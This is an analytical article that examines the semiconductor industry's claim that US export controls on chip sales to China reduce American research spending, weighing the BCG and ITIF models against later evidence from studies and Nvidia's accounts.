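# The argument that chip sales to China fund US semiconductor research

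## What the argument claims and who makes it

The US semiconductor industry argues that limits on chip sales to China cut the revenue that pays for American research. With less research, US firms would later make weaker products, and the United States would eventually lose its technical lead. The industry has made this argument since before the broadest limits took effect in 2022.

### Export controls and the cost of a chip

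Export controls are US rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a government license for them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. It uses the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may receive controlled US goods only under license. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the list is for organizations that take part, or might take part, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The best known is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, which lost access to many US products in May 2019.

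The rules of October 2022 restricted whole classes of technology for all of China, not just sales to named buyers. They covered the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence and supercomputers, the machines China would need to make such chips itself, and some goods that foreign factories make with US technology. They also limited the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip plants. Further rules in 2023 and 2024 closed gaps, including one for chips that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed for China to fall just under the first limits. Much of the trade was still allowed, including trade in older generations of chip technology.

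Chip companies worry about lost sales more than most companies do because they spend so much before they sell anything. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, centers its case against the controls on these upfront costs. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that a 5-nanometer chip costs about $540 million to design, compared with $175 million for an older 10-nanometer chip. A factory for the newer chips costs another $5.4 billion.

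ITIF then gives the example of an imaginary firm that spends $400,000 before making its first unit, pays $10,000 to make each one, and sells them for about $14,500. Each sale puts $4,500 toward the fixed cost, so the firm breaks even at about the 89th unit. If export controls hold its market to 75 units, it loses $62,500, whereas a market of 100 would earn it $50,000. If the firm also puts 20 percent of its revenue into new research, that takes $2,900 out of each sale and leaves $1,600 for the fixed cost, so it has to sell 250 units to break even.

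### The virtuous circle

US chip firms have unusually large sales and an unusually high research intensity, which is research and development spending divided by revenue. The industry holds that sales pay for research, research leads to better products, and better products bring more sales. It calls this loop the "virtuous circle" or "virtuous cycle".

The figures usually cited for the argument come from *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (2020), by Varas and Varadarajan, two partners at Boston Consulting Group. In 2018, US firms held 48 percent of the world market and earned about $226 billion in revenue. They spent 17 percent of that on research, while chip firms in other regions spent 7 to 14 percent of theirs. US firms' gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, was 62 percent, 11 percentage points above the rest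 of the world. About 80 percent of their revenue came from export markets, since US buyers made up less than a quarter of world demand.

"Export" here means a sale to a foreign customer, and most of these chips never pass through an American port. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2022) puts US firms' 2021 sales at $257.5 billion and semiconductor exports from the United States at $62 billion. US companies design many chips that factories in Asia make, which is one reason the controls have to cover goods made abroad.

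Estimates of how much of the revenue depends on China differ. Varas and Varadarajan estimate that Chinese device makers bought $49 billion of US chips in 2018, or 22 percent of the industry's revenue. The association gives 36 percent for 2021. Most of the gap probably comes from the method of counting. Varas and Varadarajan assign a chip to the country of the company that designs the finished device, so they do not count a chip in an American phone assembled in China as Chinese demand. A count by place of delivery would include it. Controls aimed at Chinese companies put the smaller amount at risk, and the controls in force cover only part of that.

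The imaginary firm in ITIF's example keeps 31 cents of each dollar after production costs, half the 62 percent margin of the average US chip firm in 2018. The example is right about the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size.

### The four links

On the industry's account, export controls drive the circle in reverse. Varas and Varadarajan write of a "downward spiral" of shrinking share and margins once a country loses its leadership. Laid out as a chain, the argument has four links:

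1. Controls block sales to China.
2. The blocked sales reduce US firms' total revenue.
3. Lower revenue reduces their research.
4. Less research costs the United States its lead.

A blocked sale counts as a loss from export controls only if the Chinese customer would otherwise have bought the American chip. China has its own policy of localization, which means replacing foreign chips and chipmaking tools with Chinese ones, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing already restricts foreign firms' access to the market as Chinese firms become more capable. US firms would therefore have lost some of these sales even without controls. But counting only blocked sales could also understate the loss. In *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association on the Interim Final Rule* (2023), its response to the October 2022 rules, SIA said that foreign companies often "design out" American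 parts that no rule covers, because they cannot follow the rules or fear the next ones. It thought that this reaction "may far exceed the direct regulatory impact".

Total revenue falls only if the seller also fails to find another buyer. In a supply-limited market, makers can sell all they produce, so a chip refused to a Chinese company goes to another buyer and revenue stays about the same. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has rejected the idea that growth elsewhere makes up for the loss. "You're not going to replace China," he said in December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank that published the conversation as *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). But when a Bloomberg interviewer asked how Nvidia had made up for lost Chinese revenue, he replied, "We have a whole bunch of engines firing right now", according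 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says Trump's tariff plan is 'utterly visionary'*. The second answer undercuts the first unless Nvidia could have made additional chips for China on top of what it sold elsewhere.

The argument assumes that firms spend less on research when they lose revenue. This holds if they treat research as a fixed share of revenue, as Varas and Varadarajan assume for the lowest of their forecasts of lost research money. But of each dollar of revenue in 2018, about 38 cents went on making the chips and 17 on research, which left 45 cents for overheads, taxes and profit. A firm that loses a dollar of sales can take the whole loss out of profit and leave research alone, or protect its profit and cut research by more than 17 cents. The argument's arithmetic doesn't determine which it will do. In its own 2022 report, the association observes that research spending by US firms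 tends to be "consistently high, regardless of cycles in annual sales". This counts against the argument, though a firm might maintain its research through a bad year and still cut it after losing a market for good.

The effects of these steps multiply. If firms resell half of the blocked chips at the same price and cut research by 17 cents for every dollar of revenue they lose, each dollar of blocked sales reduces research spending by about 8.5 cents. If they resell all of the chips at the same price, research spending does not fall.

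Even if American research declined, the United States could still keep its lead, because the lead also depends on how fast China advances. The government imposed the controls partly to slow China down. The argument therefore holds only if the harm to American research outweighs the harm to Chinese chipmaking. The Congressional Research Service points out that business with China before 2018 brought US firms revenue and also let China develop some competitive capabilities.

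### An absolute and a relative version

People use the same slogan for two different claims. The absolute version is that US firms do less research than they would without the controls, which can be true even if research budgets grow every year. Shilov, in *U.S. Sanctions Against China Could Hurt Own Domestic Industry*, summarized the association's position after the October 2022 rules: the US industry would "live and prosper" without Chinese customers but would develop quicker with them.

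In the relative version of the argument, Chinese and other rivals gain the sales that US firms lose and use the money to do more research. This can be true even if US research spending does not fall, but it requires rivals whose products are good enough to win the orders. Varas and Varadarajan expected the restrictions of early 2020 to reduce US firms' share of the world market by eight percentage points. They expected half of that to go to Chinese firms, two points to South Korean firms, and the rest to firms in Japan, Europe and elsewhere.

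ITIF makes both claims in one paragraph, saying that American companies "will have less to invest in critically needed R&D" and that the controls "enable China to gain scale". The association also makes both claims in its 2023 comments. It says that the industry's progress depends on export income to pay for research, and that foreign firms not subject to the controls can "use that income for research and development to out-compete" firms that are.

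The distinction affects what would count as a remedy. If Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea adopt the same controls, their companies can no longer take the orders that US firms have to refuse, which removes part of the relative harm. The absolute harm remains, because US firms still go without the revenue and Chinese firms still face less foreign competition at home.

### The industry association

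The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members account for 99 percent of the US industry by revenue, is the main proponent of the argument. Its wording has changed little. In July 2021 testimony, before the October 2022 rules, SIA (2021) said that "revenue from global sales sustains the high levels of research investment" that firms need to stay competitive. Its 2022 report says that "sales leadership enables the U.S. industry to invest more into R&D". The next year's report, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *SIA Report Highlights Importance of Chinese Market to Chip Industry*, warned that without global markets US companies "lose the scale necessary to finance both capital expansions and research and development". SIA's *Winning the Chip Race* (2025), a set of requests to the incoming Trump administration and Congress, said that excessive rules "risk ceding strategic markets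 and weakening American semiconductor competitiveness globally".

In its 2023 comments, the association accepted that targeted controls are necessary for national security and praised the government for trying to bring allies in. If the allies would not join, it wanted Washington to license sales for civilian use wherever comparable foreign products were available. In the 2025 document, it again asked for controls that are "narrowly targeted" and that other supplier countries share. The association objects to broad controls and to the United States acting alone, and the second objection fits the relative version of the argument much better than the absolute one.

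The association's members sell the chips in question. It also commissioned the Boston Consulting Group study, although the consultancy takes sole responsibility for the analysis. A single company can have a great deal at stake. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang said that the ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit US limits, had made the company write off $5.5 billion and walk away from $15 billion of sales. He put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) reports that by October 2025 he was saying the company's share there had dropped to zero. These interests don't make the argument false, but firms with so much to gain from a change of policy are not neutral forecasters of the policy's effects.

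### Nvidia's version

Nvidia has more at stake in the AI chip rules than any other company, but it has rarely tied its Chinese revenue to its research. The clearest such statement is from the CSIS conversation, where Huang said that US companies should "compete around the world, feel this flywheel of funding our R&D". He was talking about world sales in general, though earlier in the talk he had complained that the United States had conceded the Chinese market. Elsewhere he tends to give other reasons. He cited profits, scale and taxes to Stratechery, and export revenue, taxes and jobs in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* in May 2026.

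Huang's main reason is software developers. Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, a software platform the company has built up over many years, and he describes a separate feedback loop around it. As more chips come into use, more developers write programs for them, which makes the chips more useful and increases Nvidia's sales. He says that half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they have to work on Huawei's chips, he argues, Huawei will benefit from this loop instead, and Chinese AI models that run best on Chinese hardware will spread to other countries. This is a relative argument, but it does not depend on research funding.

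The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Huang on this in April 2026, pointing out that American AI companies already run their models on several makers' chips, and that Chinese buyers of Teslas and iPhones had not stayed loyal once good Chinese cars and phones appeared. Huang answered that people can easily change car brands from one day to the next, while a computing platform is hard to leave. He also asked Patel to concede that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial", which was about as close as he came in that exchange to the association's argument.

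## How much research spending the industry's models put at risk

Two published models subtract some or all of US chip firms' sales to China from their revenue and estimate how much research spending would be lost as a result. Varas and Varadarajan published theirs in March 2020, more than two years before the controls on AI chips. ITIF published a simpler one in November 2025.

### The 2020 model

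Varas and Varadarajan divide the 2018 world market into 32 product lines, such as graphics processors and image sensors, and estimate how much Chinese device makers bought in each line and from which suppliers. There are no complete public data on these purchases, so they mostly assume that a supplier's share in China matches its share worldwide. On that basis, they estimate that US firms supplied about 45 percent of Chinese demand.

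The model then needs a rule for when a Chinese company drops its American supplier. Companies on the Entity List have no choice and replace everything. For companies that can still buy American chips, it depends on the alternatives:

- If at least one non-US supplier has 10 percent or more of the world market, they replace 50 to 100 percent of their US purchases.
- If there are only smaller alternatives, which together hold 10 percent or more, they replace 30 to 40 percent.
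- If US firms hold more than 90 percent of the market, they replace nothing.

Graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI, were in the last group. Under these rules, Chinese companies would have kept buying them until a ban stopped the sales.

The first scenario keeps the restrictions of early 2020 in place, and US revenue falls by $36 billion, or 16 percent. Banned sales make up only $8 billion of this. Another $19 billion, more than half of the forecast loss, is lost because companies that are still free to buy American chips switch suppliers as a precaution. That figure rests on an assumption about how worried Chinese buyers would become. Weaker research then costs US firms $8 billion in later sales, and shifts among device makers cost $1 billion.

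In the second scenario, decoupling, the United States bans chip sales to all Chinese customers, who replace American chips even where US firms hold over 90 percent of the market. US chip firms' revenue falls by $83 billion, or 37 percent. They lose $62 billion from banned sales and $25 billion from weaker research, and gain back $4 billion from shifts among device makers.

In both scenarios, the loss is relative to 2018, and some of it would have occurred without new restrictions. Varas and Varadarajan expected China's localization policy alone to cut US revenue by 3 to 9 percent. If they were right, the restrictions account for 7 to 13 of the 16 percentage points lost in the first scenario.

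### From lost revenue to lost research

The lower forecasts of lost research assume that firms keep spending the same share of their revenue on research. US firms spent about $40 billion on research in 2018. Under these forecasts, they would cut that by $5 billion (13 percent) in the first scenario and by at least $12 billion (30 percent) under decoupling.

If research spending stayed a constant share of revenue, it would fall as much as revenue does, by 16 percent in the first scenario and 37 percent under decoupling, rather than by 13 and 30 percent. The method in the appendix explains most of the gap. The model bases the research cuts on the first round of lost sales, then adds the further sales that US firms lose because of those cuts. In the first scenario, the first round is $28 billion, or 12 percent of revenue, which is close to the 13 percent research cut. Under decoupling, it is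 $58 billion, or 26 percent, which is further from the 30 percent cut.

The higher forecasts, research cuts of 25 and 60 percent, assume that firms protect shareholders' returns. US chip revenue grew by 10 percent a year from 2013 to 2018, and that growth was the main driver of share prices. If revenue shrinks, firms need higher profit margins to give investors the return they require for the risk, known as the industry's cost of capital. They do this partly by cutting research, which falls from $40 billion to $16 billion under decoupling.

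This is a weak basis for a forecast because share prices can fall. Existing shareholders would take the loss, and new investors could then earn a normal return without any cut in research. In the higher forecast, firms also cut more than half of their research spending under decoupling, even though the industry itself says this spending produces their future sales.

### The 2025 model

ITIF's model is close to a single multiplication. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, takes most of the inputs from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) and asks what would happen if US firms lost the whole Chinese market at once:

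1. World chip sales in 2024 were $630.5 billion. China bought 24 percent of them, or $151.3 billion.
2. US firms supplied 50.7 percent of China's purchases, or $76.7 billion.
3. US firms spent 17.7 percent of their revenue on research, and 17.7 percent of $76.7 billion is $13.6 billion, which Long rounds to $14 billion.
4. Their research spending in 2024 was $56.2 billion, so the loss is 24 percent.

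The 24 percent is China's share of US chip revenue, whatever research intensity is assumed. The $56.2 billion is 17.7 percent of US firms' total revenue of $318 billion, so the 17.7 percent cancels out.

Long also runs three milder scenarios, in which US firms lose 50, 25 or 10 percent of their Chinese revenue. The 10 percent case represents Entity List restrictions. These percentages are assumed inputs to the model.

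| Share of Chinese revenue lost | Lost sales, first year | Lost research, first year | Lost research, fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | $15.3 billion |
| 50 percent | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 25 percent | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 10 percent (Entity List) | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion |

Long calls the full break hypothetical and says that the United States has imposed only limited controls. The break would end sales of memory, analog chips and sensors as well as AI chips. The $15 billion of H20 sales that Huang said Nvidia had given up is about a fifth of the $76.7 billion.

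In the fifth year after a full break, US firms spend $57 billion on research instead of $72 billion. That is still slightly more than they spent in 2024, so this is a loss in the absolute sense of the argument. The shortfall shrinks from 24 percent at first to 21 percent after five years and 17 percent after ten, because Long expects US sales outside China to grow faster than sales to China. US firms' share of the world market recovers slightly, from 38 percent in the fifth year to 40 percent in the tenth. Long warns that US firms could fall behind, but the calculation doesn't include any effect of lost research on later sales, and only the 2020 model includes that downward spiral.

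The inputs are also uncertain. The 17.7 percent figure comes from a European Union survey of company research. The Semiconductor Industry Association puts US research in 2024 at $70.0 billion, or 22 percent of revenue, which would raise the research loss from a full break to $16.9 billion. Another page of the same factbook lists the Chinese market at $185.1 billion instead of $151.3 billion. At the same US share, the lost sales would be about $94 billion.

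A larger problem is that the association's count includes chips for foreign brands' devices assembled in China, which makes the estimated losses too high. Excluding those chips, Varas and Varadarajan put the Chinese market in 2018 at $109 billion instead of about $160 billion. Applying the same proportion to 2024 would reduce the lost sales to about $52 billion and the lost research to about $9 billion. Foreign brands could move their assembly out of China and keep buying American chips, and the 2020 model puts the loss from such moves at zero.

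### The average dollar and the last dollar

Both models use average research intensity, but the argument depends on the marginal figure, which is how much research spending changes when revenue changes by one dollar. A company that spends an average of 18 cents per dollar of revenue on research might cut research spending by only 5 cents when it loses a dollar of sales, because its next generation of chips costs as much to design as before.

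The modelers assume that firms will keep spending the same share of revenue on research, and they regard this as a cautious assumption. Varas and Varadarajan expect firms to cut research in line with revenue "at a minimum", because firms will want to maintain their profit margins. Long writes that the share generally falls when revenue does, but keeps it constant "for a more conservative estimate".

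The 2020 study supports this with one historical case. Lucent, Nortel and Motorola, the leading North American makers of telecommunications equipment, lost 45 percent of their combined revenue between 2000 and 2005, after the dot-com crash. They kept spending 12 percent of revenue on research, so their research spending fell in proportion, from $12 billion to $6.7 billion. European firms later bought all three.

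US chipmakers responded differently to the same crash. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, their sales dropped steeply in 2001 and 2002 while research spending held up better, so research rose as a share of sales. That share fell in 2003–2004 and again in 2020–2021, when sales grew faster than firms had expected and research did not keep pace. Research spending changed less than revenue in both directions, which is evidence against Long's claim about what generally happens, and it comes from the source of most of Long's inputs. It is weaker evidence about a permanent loss of revenue, because chipmakers in 2001 could expect their customers to return, whereas the telecommunications firms' revenue was still far down five years later.

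Recent growth gives a rough estimate of how much research spending rises with each extra dollar of sales. LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, reports that US chip firms sold $425 billion in 2025, nearly twice the 2018 figure, and spent $76.8 billion on research. Compared with the association's totals for 2024, revenue rose by about $107 billion and research by about $7 billion, or 6 cents for each extra dollar. At that rate, losing $76.7 billion of sales would cut research by about $5 billion, a third of what Long forecasts. One boom year probably understates the long-run effect, since firms need time to hire engineers and start projects. Still, the range from 6 to 22 cents is so wide that the models' results depend mostly on this rate, which neither model estimates.

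### Who takes the lost sales

Long's model assumes that when US firms lose a Chinese customer, they sell nothing extra to anyone else. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), offers some support for this. It found that in the three years after export controls hit their Chinese customers, US suppliers did not form new relationships with replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. But a firm can also sell more to its existing customers, which matters most in a supply-limited market. The model also ignores the possibility that South Korean and Taiwanese firms will divert chips to China, leaving customers elsewhere for American firms to supply.

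Long assigns all of the lost sales to foreign firms, in proportion to their existing shares of the world market for each type of chip. After a full break, South Korean firms gain $20.6 billion, European Union firms $15.3 billion, Taiwanese firms $14.1 billion and Japanese firms $12.3 billion. Mainland Chinese firms gain only $9.1 billion, or 12 percent of the total. In the fifth year they hold 7.5 percent of the world market instead of 6.3 percent.

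That is a problem for the relative version of the argument, in which lost American sales pay for Chinese research. Chinese chip firms spend 9.2 percent of their revenue on research, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, so an extra $9.1 billion of sales would add about $0.8 billion to that spending. Firms in countries friendly to the United States would gain the most. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the New York Fed report's co-authors accepts that controls cost US firms sales but says that what matters is their competitive position relative to foreign firms. On that view, the remedy is to block foreign suppliers too. Long assumes that Washington does not use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology.

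But the $9.1 billion is probably too low. All of the lost sales are in China, where Chinese firms are close to their customers and have government support, and world market shares don't reflect those advantages. Long also assumes that US firms have the same share of the Chinese market for every type of chip. That assumption produces $20.1 billion of lost memory sales, most of which go to South Korea, even though US firms have only 25 percent of the world memory market. In the 2020 model's first scenario, Chinese firms gained about half of the lost sales. Half of Long's total would be $38 billion, enough to pay for about $3.5 billion of Chinese research. The relative version therefore holds only if Chinese firms do much better than they do in ITIF's own model.

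### A model in which broad restrictions help

Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) ask in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* whether the United States as a whole gains or loses from "sabotage", their term for making foreign producers less productive, for instance by denying them equipment. Crosignani and colleagues cite the paper as showing that comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could raise US welfare.

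The paper starts from a standard trade model with two countries, in which whichever country can make a good more cheaply produces it for both. Suppose the United States makes foreign chip producers slightly less productive. They are still the cheaper source, so production stays abroad and Americans simply pay more. If the damage is great enough, production moves to the United States. That raises demand for American workers, whose wages rise relative to foreign wages and buy more imports. Against this, Americans now pay for chips that cost more to make. In the simplest version, the net gain in real income is approximately:

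ε × [ 1/(1 + θ) × 1/(1 − Φ) − log(c) ]

Here ε is the share of goods affected, θ measures how strongly trade responds to costs, Φ is the share of imports in US spending, and c is the American cost of making the good divided by the foreign cost. With the paper's import share of 7.7 percent and θ at 2, the first term is 0.36, and the United States gains if its costs are less than about 43 percent above foreign costs. With θ at 4, the limit is about 24 percent.

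For chips, Liu and colleagues use a fuller formula in which both countries make and trade them. They assume that Americans buy 57 percent of their chips from abroad and that chips make up 0.5 percent of consumption. With θ at 2, US real income rises by about 0.2 percent if all of that foreign production moves to the United States, does not change if about 70 percent moves, and falls slightly if only a third does. With θ at 4, even the full move brings almost no gain.

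"Foreign" in this model means everywhere outside the United States. The paper puts China's share of the world chip market at 22 percent, so stopping Chinese production alone would probably fall in the range where US income drops. The result is less favorable to controls on China than the short citation suggests.

The model also leaves out retaliation by the other country, and it does not include research. In slides about the paper, Liu and colleagues list allied countries, economies of scale and change over time as matters for later work. The last two are central to the industry's argument, so the paper cannot settle whether lost sales weaken American research. A policy could raise US income through higher wages even while chip firms spent less on research.

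## What happened to sales and research after the controls

Studies by economists provide fairly good evidence that export controls reduced US firms' revenue. Two smaller studies looked at chip firms' research budgets, and neither found that these fell.

### What the suppliers lost

Crosignani and colleagues made the most careful estimate of the losses. They recorded when the Commerce Department added Chinese organizations to the Entity List or two related lists, and used a commercial database to find those organizations' American suppliers. They compared each supplier with US firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no customer on the lists at the time. The comparison runs from three years before a listing to three years after. It covers all industries, though most of the affected suppliers make electronics or industrial machinery.

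In the 20 days after a customer's listing, the average supplier's share price fell by 2.5 percent, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. That is a loss of $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156 of them. The $130 billion is lost market value, so it isn't comparable with the yearly sales losses in the industry's models. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to similar firms. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its average level.

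American suppliers also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and they formed fewer new ones. (Crosignani and colleagues put the drop in new relationships at 60 to 68 percent, but their coefficients imply about 40 percent. They seem to have lost a minus sign in the conversion.) In 2020, Varas and Varadarajan had predicted a loss of this kind because they expected worried Chinese buyers to switch suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest instead that the suppliers pulled back because they feared their goods would reach a listed company. Their data show when relationships ended but not who ended them.

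Because the suppliers found no replacements, their total number of customers fell by about 13 percent over the next three years. Similarly, *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a paper on the US Census Bureau's website, reports that US firms affected by the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries.

Some findings support the relative version of the industry's argument. Chinese companies on the lists formed about 50 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Revenue at their existing suppliers in US-allied economies, such as Japan, South Korea and the European Union, rose by 14 to 17 percent relative to similar firms. But these suppliers' profits did not rise measurably, so it is unclear how much extra money they had for research.

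Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. They take this as a sign that the suppliers' long-term investment opportunities had not changed much. But they did not measure research spending. Chip designers that outsource manufacturing spend far more on engineers than on buildings, and some of the lost jobs may have been in research.

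The company accounts in the study end in 2022, so they show almost nothing about the broad controls of October 2022. The main estimates also exclude 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Excluding them makes a large estimated effect more likely, although Crosignani and colleagues report similar but noisier results when they include those cases.

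### Research budgets

In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024), Andreas Schumacher sorted the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which are based in the United States and allied countries, by what their managers had told investors about the controls. He then compared each group's research spending in the two years before and after the controls.

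After the Huawei listing of May 2019, research spending rose by about 30 percent at both the affected companies and the others. Patent filings rose by 21 percent at the affected companies and 12 percent at the others. After the October 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68 percent at the affected companies and 27 percent at the others. Schumacher found no case of managers saying on investor calls that the controls had reduced innovation, though managers have good reason to sound confident to investors.

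The 68 percent figure does not show that the controls were harmless. The controls covered chips and tools for building AI data centers, just before demand for them soared. The affected companies would probably have outgrown the others anyway, and their research might have grown faster without the controls. Schumacher himself lists the AI boom as a possible explanation, along with government subsidies and the leading firms' large profits. The averages also count each company equally, so a few fast-growing companies can greatly affect the average for a small group.

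The 2019 comparison is fairer because it predates the AI boom, and it shows no gap in research growth. But it tests the effect of losing one large customer and its affiliates, a much smaller loss than a national market. Schumacher also chose the companies by their place in the index in September 2024, so any that had shrunk and dropped out by then are missing.

*The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity* (Compton, 2026), a senior thesis at the University of South Carolina, used a more formal version of the same comparison to test the effects of the October 2022 controls. It found no significant effect on research spending or on intangible assets such as patents. The AI boom complicates this result too, because it could have raised research at the affected firms and offset any decline caused by the controls.

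The studies are good evidence against a collapse in research, but a moderate effect would be hard to detect in either one. The research loss in Long's mildest scenario, $1.4 billion, is less than 3 percent of the industry's research spending. Nobody could identify a change of that size among 30 companies whose budgets were growing by 27 to 68 percent, so the studies can't rule it out.

### The 2020 forecast and the record

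Varas and Varadarajan forecast that the restrictions of early 2020 would reduce US firms' share of the world chip market from 48 percent to about 40 percent. The Semiconductor Industry Association put that share at 50.4 percent for 2024, even though Washington had added much broader controls by then.

The rise does not by itself refute the forecast of what the restrictions would do to US sales, because US firms could have lost Chinese customers while gaining even more sales elsewhere for unrelated reasons. AI provided a very large gain of this kind. Nvidia's revenue was $27.0 billion in fiscal 2023, according to *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*, and $130.5 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025 and roughly matches calendar 2024. Subtracting that $103.5 billion increase from both the US and world totals for 2024 lowers the US share to about 41 percent.

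This rough calculation probably overstates Nvidia's effect, because the company's revenue includes networking equipment and complete systems, which chip market statistics may not count in full. A figure close to 40 percent also does not prove the forecast right, because other US firms could have done worse for reasons unrelated to China. Testing the forecast would require an estimate of what US firms would have sold without the restrictions.

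The forecast of research spending was less accurate. Varas and Varadarajan expected spending to fall by at least $5 billion from about $40 billion, but the association puts it at $70.0 billion in 2024. Nvidia accounted for only about $13 billion of that, so the other US firms spent about $57 billion. That is more than the whole industry spent in 2018, although inflation explains some of the increase.

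They did this without much sales growth. If Nvidia's revenue had stayed at its fiscal 2023 level, the industry's revenue in 2024 would have been about $214 billion, down from $226 billion in 2018. Research spending held up better than revenue, as it did after the dot-com crash, though firms may again have expected sales to recover.

### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia lost more AI chip sales to the controls than any other company, so its accounts are the best place to look for an effect on research. The figures below come from its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) and the collected financial statements. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

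| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share | Research spending | Research intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20 percent | $8.7 billion | 14.2 percent |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19 percent | $12.9 billion | 9.9 percent |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9 percent | $18.5 billion | 8.6 percent |

Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. Its China revenue therefore includes chips that Chinese companies buy for use abroad, but excludes chips they buy through Taiwanese server makers. It also includes gaming chips and other products besides AI chips.

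In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion Huang had first mentioned. Sales under licenses granted that August brought in only about $60 million. By January 2026, Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data center computing.

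Nvidia's Chinese revenue fell by $5.4 billion that year, while its revenue from other countries rose by $91 billion and its research spending rose by 43 percent. The Energy Mag reports that after the H20 restriction, Nvidia lowered the top revenue goal in its executives' bonus plan from $190 billion to $160 billion. The company's revenue then reached $215.9 billion, exceeding the original goal.

Nvidia does not seem to lack cash for research. Its net income in fiscal 2026 was $120.1 billion, more than six times its research spending. It also invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, almost as much as it spent on research.

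The gap has widened since then. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. Its operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion. It paid shareholders about three times that amount, $28.1 billion, through dividends and share buybacks.

Nvidia might still do somewhat more research if it had more Chinese revenue. In fiscal 2026, its research spending rose by about 6.5 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. At that rate, the $15 billion of H20 sales that Huang said the company had given up would have added about $1 billion to research spending, or 5 percent of the year's total. That estimate is probably too high, since Nvidia could have spent the $1 billion without those sales.

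Nvidia's position could change if demand for AI chips fell. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. In a slump, meeting those commitments would leave less money for research, and Chinese sales would matter more.

In its annual report, Nvidia also describes harms that do not depend on lost revenue. Besides the loss of developers that Huang stresses, the company expects that further controls could hinder its research teams through "deemed export" rules, which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export.

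### When production is sold out

Advocates of export controls reply that demand for AI chips has exceeded supply. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and has orders for 130. If the government blocks 20 Chinese orders, Nvidia still has 110 orders and sells all 100 chips.

Nvidia's reports from 2026 support this. In its annual report, the company says that manufacturing lead times have sometimes exceeded twelve months and that it may pay suppliers premiums and deposits to secure capacity. It expected supply constraints to limit even its gaming business from early 2026.

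In November, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from about 70 percent to 75 percent. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), management attributed the increase to rising demand and more support from suppliers. The additional five percentage points amount to about $21 billion, more than all of Nvidia's Chinese revenue in fiscal 2026. Nvidia's revenue forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter includes no sales of data center computing chips to China.

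But the reply doesn't always hold. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and the $4.5 billion charge shows that it could not simply sell its existing stock to other buyers. A ban frees factory capacity for later chips but does little to help sell chips already made. Even a sold-out seller might also be able to charge more if Chinese buyers were bidding.

Chips may also not be what Nvidia's customers lack most. Nvidia says that they also need data centers, energy and capital, and that shortages of these could reduce its sales. If American customers had no electricity for more chips, sales to Chinese customers who did would add to Nvidia's revenue.

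Supply can grow over several years because suppliers build more capacity when they expect more orders, and some of those orders could come from China. The reply that supply is limited is therefore strongest for sales lost over the next few quarters and weaker for the permanent loss of a market.

The industry responds that shortages are temporary. ITIF's argument is about "mid- to long-term competitive advantage", which a few years of record sales don't settle. Chip firms without AI customers may also have no waiting list of buyers. The suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied mostly lost their Chinese customers before the AI boom, and they are a better guide to such firms than Nvidia is.

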